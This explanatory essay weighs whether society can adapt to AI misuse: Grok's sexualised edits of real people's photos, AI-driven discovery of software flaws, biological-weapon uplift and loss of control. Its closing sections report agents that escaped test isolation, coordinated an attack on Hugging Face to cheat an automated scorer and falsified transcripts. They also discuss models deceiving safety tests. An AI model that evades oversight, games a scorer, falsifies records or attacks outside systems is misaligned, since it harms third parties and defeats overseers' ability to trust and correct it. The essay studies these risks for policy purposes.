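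On 9 January X restricted Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office replied that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Five days later, X said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. The mass public posting of such images subsided, but the block often failed. When Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, and told Grok that the people shown had not consented, it still sexualised them in 45 of the first 55 attempts.

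Governments responded faster than usual. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations in January. In February Britain brought into force a law that makes it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The government also promised to ban nudification tools. The American Take It Down Act was less help, because its requirement to remove images had not yet taken effect and its definition of an intimate image does not cover images of women in bikinis.

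X changed Grok in about three weeks because regulators threatened the company and users were angry. If people had grown used to the images, X would have had less reason to act.

### Protecting the person in the picture

Public awareness partly protects a woman shown in a fake nude. If her employer knows how easily anyone can make such a picture, he is less likely to think she posed for it, and that could save her job. But he and her colleagues have still seen it. A label reading "AI-generated" also corrects the false belief without preventing the humiliation, which may be all the man who made the picture wanted.

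She could also remove every photograph of herself from the internet. This would make her harder to target, but she would lose much of her public and social life, and a classmate or colleague could still take a new photograph. Criminal law can deter people who expect to be identified, and removal orders can limit how far a picture spreads, but prosecution and removal usually begin after someone has seen it.

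The remaining defences act on the tool or on the businesses around it, so most of them are capability restrictions. Anderljung and Hazell think a restriction is justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and developers can target the misuse without blocking too much legitimate use. They describe this last condition as a trade-off between misuse and use, and it is a real difficulty for image generators in general. Their example is OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. A feature that undresses strangers is a much easier case because hardly anyone has a legitimate use for it. Without it, artists can still draw imaginary nudes, and users who want an altered picture of themselves can wait for a system that checks consent.

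Companies that serve these businesses can restrict them too, as Visa and a few banks could with spam. MrDeepFakes, the largest website for sexual deepfakes, closed for good in May 2025 after an important service provider cut it off. The same month Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models of real people, partly under pressure from payment companies. Neither step stops someone from running an open model on their own computer. But many people who would type a request under a photograph on X will not go to the trouble of running a model themselves, so removing the easy tools can spare many victims even though the capability still exists.

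Altman's window for society to adapt could at best help with deception. That harm can shrink as people learn to check where a video came from, though the evidence so far suggests that viewers have grown suspicious faster than they have learned to tell real videos from fake ones, and honest witnesses bear some of the harm. Viewers can't learn to reduce the harm of sexual degradation in the same way. A woman whose photograph Grok altered in front of her followers gains little from a public that understands AI better. The 3 million images appeared three months after Altman said he wanted to prepare society for what was coming.

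## AI that finds and exploits software flaws

Software flaws are easier to defend against than voice cloning. People can't easily stop relying on familiar voices, but the company that wrote a program can usually fix a flaw for every user once somebody reports it. A model that helps attackers find flaws can also help developers find and remove them first, so society has a specific way to adapt. How well this protects people depends on how quickly the fixes reach them.

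### From a flaw to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its owner never intended, such as read customers' records. An exploit is a way to take advantage of a vulnerability. To remove a vulnerability, someone has to find it and report it to the program's maintainer. The maintainer then writes a corrected version, called a patch, and everyone who uses the program has to install it.

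Finding serious flaws used to require scarce experts and a lot of time, which slowed down attackers as well as defenders. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that nobody had noticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

Reporting a flaw takes time because somebody has to confirm that it is real and explain it clearly. Many maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can use and inspect, are volunteers, and they now receive large numbers of worthless reports generated by AI tools. The maintainer has to check that even a one-line patch doesn't break something else.

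Installing a fix depends on the most people and can take the longest. A phone may update itself overnight, but a factory may have to stop production to restart a machine, and a hospital may own a scanner whose software only the manufacturer can change.

A published patch protects people who install it promptly, but it can also put everyone else in more danger for a while, because attackers can learn about the flaw by studying what the maintainer changed. AI makes this faster and cheaper. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For six releases of the Firefox browser, the model turned published security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

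### The dispute over disclosure

In the 1990s many researchers complained that companies ignored private reports of software flaws. Some turned to full disclosure, which meant publishing the details at once, often with a working exploit. They argued that attackers might already know about the flaw, that users could protect themselves if they knew too, and that companies wrote patches only when someone embarrassed them. Companies replied that publication helped attackers who could never have found the flaw themselves. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called full disclosure "information anarchy".

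Most researchers eventually settled on coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately and publishes it after a deadline. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the convention as 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner, so that users have time to install it.

The dispute was an early version of the disagreement about releasing AI models. Supporters of full disclosure were right that it speeds up defences. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) found that public disclosure made a company about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But threatening to publish can put much of the same pressure on the company while giving it a chance to protect its users first.

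In 2019, OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in responsible disclosure, an idea borrowed from computer security. Critics who wanted the model published immediately also drew on computer security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned both sides that software is an unusually favourable case for disclosure.

They argue that publishing dangerous knowledge helps attackers only if they can use it and would not have obtained it anyway. It helps defenders only if a good defence exists and can spread at a reasonable cost. Publishing a software flaw usually meets the conditions for helping defenders. A maintainer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it reaches users over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves.

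Locks are harder to fix than software. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that offices and apartment buildings use, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building. Some dangers have no good remedy. There is still no vaccine against HIV, and knowing how to enrich uranium doesn't help anyone design better bomb shelters.

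Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI research to favour defenders less than software disclosure does, because attacks that use AI often exploit social habits, such as trusting the voice of one's boss. This concern may apply less to a model that finds software flaws, since those can be patched, but releasing a model that can find thousands of flaws is different from telling a maintainer about one. The maintainer has to fix all the serious flaws, while an attacker may need only one that somebody has left open.

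Shevlane and Dafoe think publication most helps attackers who can use a discovery but couldn't make it themselves. A model that both finds a flaw and writes the exploit also helps people with much less skill.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner describes an "adaptation buffer", the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. The concept allows for restrictions that aren't expected to last. Toner observes that the best models get more expensive to build while any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer within a couple of years. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, she therefore thinks that a permanent ban would need increasingly harsh enforcement.

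She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to suspect anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner complains that opponents of such controls often stop there, as if their failure removed the danger. She proposes using the buffer to prepare, because defenders already know by then what attackers will soon be able to do. For example, governments could help power and water operators rework their security, and companies could build the newest models into defensive software before criminals get equivalents.

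A buffer gets longer if people predict the danger earlier or if developers temporarily hold back the capability. Toner accepts some limits on capabilities for this reason.

She excludes loss of control from the argument, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. She also excludes policies aimed at the most advanced systems of the day. Export controls on chips, for instance, can limit who builds the largest computing clusters even though they can't keep an older capability from spreading.

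Even for misuse, Toner doesn't promise that buffers will be long enough. A new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Infrastructure companies might need longer than the buffer to change their practices, or several new threats might arrive at once. She still thinks using the available time is better than trying to stop the spread for good.

### The case against extraordinary restrictions

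Narayanan and Kapoor are warier of restrictions than Toner. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government limits on what companies can release. They consider an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who aren't responsible for the misuse, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. A restriction that meets one of these conditions can still be justified, but it needs a stronger case.

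The US government, for example, once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it to hide their messages. The government even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations loosened the rules, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

They also point out that programmers have had tools that find flaws at superhuman scale for years, and that anyone can download them. Defenders gained from these tools because they could run them with full access to their own systems. This is good evidence that defenders can benefit from a public capability, but the newest AI models can do more than the older tools. Fuzzers, the best-known of those tools, feed a program odd inputs until something goes wrong. A specialist then usually has to work out whether an attacker could exploit the fault, which is work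 the newest models can largely do themselves.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the change may be rough. They note that 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline in the internet's early years, and think earlier government action might have reduced the damage. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and accept that restricting access may help in the short run. Their main recommendation is to pay for security testing in places that can't afford it.

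Kapoor and Narayanan agree with Toner that a delay of some months is worth little unless defenders use it. It is harder to decide what to do if the delay ends before the hospitals are ready. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that a government would then keep extending its controls, but they admit that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. Their case shows that resilience would be the better policy if governments carried it out, but the argument that society will adapt depends on a forecast that they will.

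### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company didn't release the model to the public, but gave access to a group of organisations called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had a comparable model. This restricted release was an adaptation buffer in practice, because it gave defenders a head start.

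About 50 partners took part at first. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic didn't say how many of the more than 10,000 flaws had patches.

It gave fuller figures for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, which many companies' products depend on.

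| Progress by 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that now had a patch | 75 |

The 530 reports include some that Anthropic sent unchecked at maintainers' request. Only one in seven of the reported flaws had a patch. That share was bound to rise, since most of the reports were recent and the 90-day deadline had not passed. Anthropic may also have missed patches that maintainers released quietly. But Anthropic acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

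Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. If that average covers only patched flaws, it leaves out the slowest cases. There was also a long queue of flaws to check before patching. If checking the first 1,752 took two months, checking the remaining 4,450 at the same rate would take another five.

Companies fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security service patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using a weaker model that was already for sale. They didn't have to persuade a volunteer to do the work. This suggests that AI discovery helps most when whoever finds a flaw can also fix it.

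Most of the first partners named in April were large technology companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners on 2 June, including organisations in healthcare, power and water. Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. Even after the expansion, almost everyone still depended on a small group to find and fix flaws for them. That can work well for shared software, but not for a hospital's badly configured network, which the hospital has to repair itself.

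### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic's exclusive lead was short. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview in its cyber tests, The Decoder reported. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. The security expert Bruce Schneier made the same point in May and linked to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well when its user gave it more guidance (Schneier, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*).

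But OpenAI had not given the public access to all of GPT-5.5's capabilities. OpenAI (2026) described its safeguards as the company's strongest so far, intended to reduce misuse while allowing legitimate work. If they held, ordinary users had a more limited tool than AISI's results suggested, so the quality of the safeguards mattered as much as the release date.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release of such models, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. On 9 June it released one, Fable 5, which it described as safe for general use. Questions on some sensitive topics went to a less capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the safeguards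 had improved that fast or the company had relaxed its standard.

The US government later issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. This comes close to the unilateral action that Kapoor and Narayanan oppose. By 1 September Anthropic had made an improved version, Fable 5.1, generally available, while only vetted partners could use Mythos 5.1 (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because of its hacking ability. According to Fortune (2026), the model had found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's tests, and the company was reporting them to the software's maintainers.

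Open-weight models matter more for the length of the buffer, because nobody can enforce their safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months. The two groups used different tests and models, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap widened after July. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in AISI's July tests, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI.

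The buffer ended roughly six to seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, between early October and early November 2026. This estimate is uncertain because the lag varies, and AISI cautioned that its measurements didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Restricting Mythos could not keep the capability from attackers permanently, but it gave defenders time. Mozilla and others removed hundreds of flaws before anyone could download a comparable model. The policy analyst Tom Uren undervalued that time when he concluded by June that open-weight progress had made the debate over restricting Mythos "moot" (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026).

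Software companies kept using that time to fix flaws. In early November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said major providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

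Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said attacks had become cheaper largely because attackers could combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC thought good basic security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attackers were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might make them harder to spot.

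These attacks show a limit of Glasswing. A partner with the best model can remove an unknown flaw from Windows, but that doesn't help an organisation that has left an old password exposed or ignored last year's patches. AI makes such neglect more dangerous because an attacker can search many systems for these weaknesses at once, with little effort.

### The December test

AISI published the results of a harder test on 1 December. Its previous simulated company network was small and weakly defended, and in April Mythos Preview became the first model to break into it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a new network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing and securing the network with a security company, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

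| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The models worked without human help and built or repaired their own tools when needed, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test to last "a lot longer".

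The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public could not have got the same results from the released versions. Nobody was defending the network during the attack, and an alert security team might have noticed the models. A setup error also gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. But the cost was low enough for an attacker to try many networks and keep only the successes.

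If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, anyone could download a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra by about March or April 2027. Defenders would have roughly as long to prepare as they had after Mythos Preview, but they would face a much more capable attacker. The public demonstration at least shows them what to prepare for, without giving attackers the unrestricted model.

### Can organisations patch in time?

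A six-month buffer gives a software company enough time to write many patches, but whether its customers can install them in that time depends on the customer.

Verizon's 2024 study of data breaches measured how quickly organisations fixed flaws that attackers were already known to exploit. Half of these flaws were still open 55 days after a patch became available, and about 8% were still open after a year. Attackers typically began scanning the internet for such flaws within five days. Larger organisations with security staff could therefore deal with most urgent flaws within a six-month buffer, but even they left some open, and attackers look for those.

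Firms take longer to clear a larger backlog of software flaws. In 2019 the companies Kenna Security and Cyentia found that a typical firm, whatever its size, could fix about one in ten of its open vulnerabilities in a month. At that rate about half the backlog would remain after six and a half months, even if nobody discovered a new flaw. Firms can fix the most dangerous flaws first, so the remaining half would be less serious than average. But AI is speeding up the discovery of new flaws, which adds to the backlog.

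In 2017, two months was too short for many English hospitals to install a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Microsoft released the patch in March, and the English health service's technology agency told hospitals to install it. The WannaCry attack came 59 days after the patch. According to Britain's National Audit Office, it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run England's hospitals and other health services, and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows for which the patch was available. This was a single attack, so it doesn't show how long hospitals normally take to install patches.

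Few good measurements of patching cover small organisations, partly because the companies that study it get their data from customers who pay for security software. In the British government's 2023 survey, only 31% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, down from 43% in 2021. Most of the fall was among smaller businesses. Some businesses without such a policy may still update promptly, since many programs update themselves. The businesses at greatest risk depend on old or specialised software and have nobody whose job is to replace it.

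Organisations could shorten these times by testing patches less, but hurried updates cause outages. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. The update wasn't a patch for a newly discovered flaw, but it showed how much damage a bad update can do when it reaches many computers at once.

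Rushing to patch flaws found by AI can also cause failures, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. The US director of national intelligence blamed such rushed patching for an outage at the National Security Agency in November. Microsoft and several other organisations had outages the same week, but officials and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked.

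Defenders have to be more careful with AI than attackers, who can usually try again if a tool makes a mistake. If a hospital lets an AI tool change its systems, a mistake could cut off access to patients' records. The NCSC's Dave Chismon warned in September that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

After the December test, the NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours and to expose fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Many hospitals and small firms will not patch that fast. Taking an old scanner or a forgotten server off the internet may help them more, because it makes the machine much harder to reach even if nobody fixes its flaws.

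## Biological weapons and loss of control

A hospital that installs a patch too late may have to cancel thousands of appointments, but it recovers and can do better next time. Trial and error depends on that second chance. Wildavsky, who made the classic case for learning from error, allowed an exception for errors nobody could recover from. That exception may cover AI models that help someone make a biological weapon and AI systems that people can no longer control.

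### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball mainly by luck.

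His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would make the same discovery, and no government could remove all the glass and metal from its territory. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide.

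Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in fundamental ways. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

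A weapon that is hard to make can still threaten civilisation if a single use does enough damage. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions, he would expect civilisation to fall within a few years.

If Bostrom is right, the first three premises of the adaptation argument can all fail. Defences may never form, because some weapons have no good defence. They may form too late, since a blogger could explain how to misuse a newly published result and leave governments only days or hours to react. The harm may also be impossible to repair, as a billion deaths would be. Bostrom also doubts that people will act once they see the danger. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of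 effort produced only limited disarmament.

The economist Robin Hanson was sceptical of Bostrom's hypothesis. In a blog post called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had never seen data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, and he warned against basing policy on extreme cases. These are good reasons not to treat every new technology as a possible black ball. They are less reassuring about a technology that specialists have particular reasons to fear, because Bostrom's hypothesis requires only one bad discovery, not a general trend.

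### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it by then had died. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

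The American government had funded the work and asked its biosecurity advisory board to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. It had never recommended this before, and its reason was the unusually large harm a pandemic could do.

Many flu researchers wanted full publication. They argued that people who tested sick birds could look for the same mutations, that other scientists could check the results and prepare vaccines, and that nature might produce such a virus anyway. Critics replied that few countries tested birds often enough to act on the information. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to stop these experiments for 60 days while the debate continued, but the pause lasted a year.

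The board changed its mind in March 2012, after the teams had revised their papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions had made the immediate danger look smaller, partly because Fouchier explained that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Partial publication had also proved impractical, because experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February had concluded that nobody had a way to give the missing details only to the scientists and officials who needed them. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

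So the board decided that the papers were less dangerous than it had feared, not that society could adapt to an engineered pandemic. The restriction failed partly because nobody had prepared a way to carry it out. No known attack has used the papers, but as with GPT-2, we can infer little about the size of the risk from one case without known harm.

Researchers at Microsoft found that AI design tools could get dangerous proteins past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They warned the suppliers and helped them fix most of the problem before publishing their findings in *Science* in October 2025. Unlike in the bird flu case, an independent biosecurity organisation holds the sensitive details and decides who may see them.

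### How long biological defences take

Suppliers can update screening software over the internet. Vaccines take longer, even though those against COVID-19 were the fastest that anyone had developed.

| Date | Event | Days since the genome appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome | 0 |
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna and American government scientists settle on a vaccine design | 2 |
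| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| 31 December 2021 | Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries have had a dose | 720 |

Scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine in two days, then needed most of a year to test and manufacture it. By the time Britain authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine, official counts had recorded about 1.5 million deaths worldwide.

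In 2021 the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have vaccines ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacturing within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. For COVID-19, the deadline would have been 20 April 2020, counting from the publication of the genome. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in 2024 that meeting it would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths. The plan relies on developing prototype vaccines in advance for virus families that might cause a pandemic, but an engineered pathogen might not resemble any of those viruses.

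Even 100 days is a long time in an epidemic. If cases double every five days, one case becomes about a million in 100 days. If masks, cleaner air and other measures slow the doubling time to ten days, one case becomes about a thousand. These measures could therefore leave many more people alive and uninfected when the vaccine arrives.

Physical defenses against germs work only if people have prepared them. In early 2020 the American government's stockpile held about 1% of the respirator masks that officials thought health workers might need during a year of a severe pandemic. Air filters and ultraviolet lamps can protect people from many airborne germs, including unfamiliar ones, but someone has to install them in each building.

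The 100 days begin only when somebody notices the disease. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar viruses in wastewater, but a virus that takes years to make people ill could spread widely before anyone looked for it. HIV circulated for decades before American doctors described the first cases of AIDS in 1981.

### From blocking to resilience

In January 2026 a Stanford student who runs a biosecurity start-up asked Altman about these dangers at a meeting with developers. According to *"We really messed up"!* (2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, he answered that the main strategy was to limit who could use the models and to add classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. He didn't think this would work for long, because the world would soon have many excellent models and could not rely on a few laboratories to block everything. He wanted to move from blocking to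 resilience, and borrowed Zaremba's comparison with fire. He was very worried, and thought that if AI caused an obvious disaster that year, biology was a reasonable guess for where it would happen.

The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme follows the same reasoning. Zaremba lists biology as one of its four areas, so biology will receive only part of the $130 million in grants. Over the coming years, the foundation plans to spend $25 billion on resilience and medical research combined. It will favour defences that work against any pathogen, including early detection, protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. The foundation also wants to make expertise, equipment and materials harder for malicious people to obtain, which is a form of restriction.

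Restrictions are most valuable while other defences are still weak, even though Altman may be right that blocking will eventually fail. Developers have acted accordingly. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies use classifiers to block dangerous biological help, ban accounts that seek it, and let vetted scientists apply for wider access.

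Such safeguards don't last on open-weight models, so in 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model still lacked this knowledge after considerable retraining, and its other abilities barely declined. But it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, so the method protects best against people who don't already have that information.

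### How much a novice gains

AI models help people with the written part of biological weapons work. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in 2025, people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan a biological attack on paper scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. In early 2026, researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio reported that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without them.

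In one trial, AI models did not clearly help novices with laboratory work. The research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out a series of biological tasks by hand. Of those with access to AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

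This suggests that practical skill was still an important barrier in 2025. But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and the models it used are now more than a year old. Its participants were also novices, whereas Bostrom's example involves a semi-skilled team. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues note in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack, including a biological one, as a credible concern.

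### When the source of harm adapts

Spammers adapted to every new filter, but they were people with limited time and something to lose. A capable AI system could try thousands of ways around a defence in a day and share the successful ones with its copies. It could also hide its failures, which would prevent people from learning from them. Spam filters improved because recipients could see the spam that got through.

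In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) calls safety testing largely circular because developers can trust a test only if the model is unable or unwilling to deceive them, which is part of what the test should establish. Developers can partly avoid this problem by examining the model's internal workings or by limiting what it can do even if it is deceptive, but neither method is reliable yet.

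People may also adapt by becoming careless. According to Wallstreetcn, Altman said at the January meeting that he had resolved never to give OpenAI's coding agent full, unsupervised access to his computer, but gave in after about two hours because its actions seemed reasonable and he disliked approving each one. He feared that people would come to trust such tools because they rarely fail, even though a failure could be catastrophic.

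### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

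METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. Its staff spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, even though METR called these agents "often-unreliable" and was investigating the same kind of system.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent the attack. In late May it saw models escaping from their test environment but let the evaluation continue, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Two employees had also warned executives that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could come out on time, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the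 Hugging Face incident* (2026).

The attack changed more minds than the earlier warnings had. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training its models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that developers might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". He had often argued for releasing AI on the grounds that society would adapt, but here he treated society's need to adapt as a reason for delay. In August OpenAI set out plans for better security, monitoring and alignment in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

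Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see the incident as evidence that people can learn before a disaster. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they observe that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. They agree with security specialists that known precautions would have stopped the attack, but they think stronger agents will need better controls. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also want more investment in controlling agents, turning existing research into usable tools, and making companies adopt those tools.

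They also admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. These concessions are important because their case that AI is a normal technology assumed that institutions would deploy it carefully.

The incident supports their view that some warnings come early. It cannot show that all of them will, because investigators learn only about failures that somebody detects, and an agent could hide its behaviour. Even in this case, it took an attack on another company to make OpenAI act on a danger it had first seen about six weeks earlier.

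### Amodei's call to slow down

Dario Amodei of Anthropic sees the same events as a sign that developers are running out of time. In January 2026, he still recommended limited rules, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that stronger measures should wait for better evidence of concrete, imminent danger.

By September he thought he had that evidence. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had hurt nobody, but he feared that within six to twelve months, between March and September 2027, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, and he published no calculation to support it.

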